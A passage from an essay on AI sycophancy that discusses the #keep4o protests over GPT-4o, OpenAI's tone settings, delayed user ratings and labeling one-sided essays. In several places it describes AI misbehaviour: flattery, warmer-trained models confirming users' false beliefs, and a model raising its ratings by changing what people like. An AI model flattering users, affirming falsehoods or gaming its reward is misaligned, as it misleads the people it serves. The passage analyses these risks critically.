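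The protests don't show that people want an assistant to manipulate them. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts and used a language model to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could count under two reasons). Flattery may well have been part of what people experienced as warmth, but these categories don't distinguish between the two.

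Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found that 27.7% of those mentioning a loss of choice also made claims about rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. One creative professional complained of losing a work partner without notice. The same reduction in flattery might have met less resistance if OpenAI had given people months to adjust.

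We also can't infer from the protests what most users wanted, because Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and everyone in both samples cared enough to use a campaign's hashtag. The protests don't show that the protesters' attachment was bad for them, either. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, though losing it might feel like losing a friend.

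### Letting users choose

OpenAI responded to the protests by giving users more control over tone. They can now pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. This addresses much of the paternalism objection, because people can have the tone they like.

Choosing a style may change more than the tone. Models that researchers had trained to be warmer confirmed more of their users' false beliefs, and someone who picks "Friendly" hasn't asked for that. OpenAI's settings may not have this effect, but a developer can check by giving the model the same 100 false claims in every style. If it corrects 80 of them in one style and 60 in another, the developer should fix the second style or disclose the difference next to the setting. Either step would bring a user's choice of that style much closer to consent.

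A developer could also ask for ratings later, for instance a month after advice about a job. Later ratings would reveal some regrets that a thumbs up at the end of the conversation can't. They would still miss people who continue to believe something false, and people who have given up on the assistant won't reply. They also shouldn't become the reward in training, because a model can raise them by changing what people like. It may be more informative to show users the strongest point the assistant left out and then ask them to rate the answer again. This takes more work, so a developer would probably do it for only a sample of conversations.

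For requests like the student's, the assistant can write a one-sided case and label it as one. The conspiracy experiments suggest that a case based on evidence needn't lose much persuasive force when it is labeled this way. This also means the label offers little protection if the evidence is false or badly incomplete. The label can also be lost when the student pastes the text into an email. A label is more useful if it names what is missing, such as the cost of storing nuclear waste, because the student already knows the essay is one-sided and a specific omission gives her something to look up.
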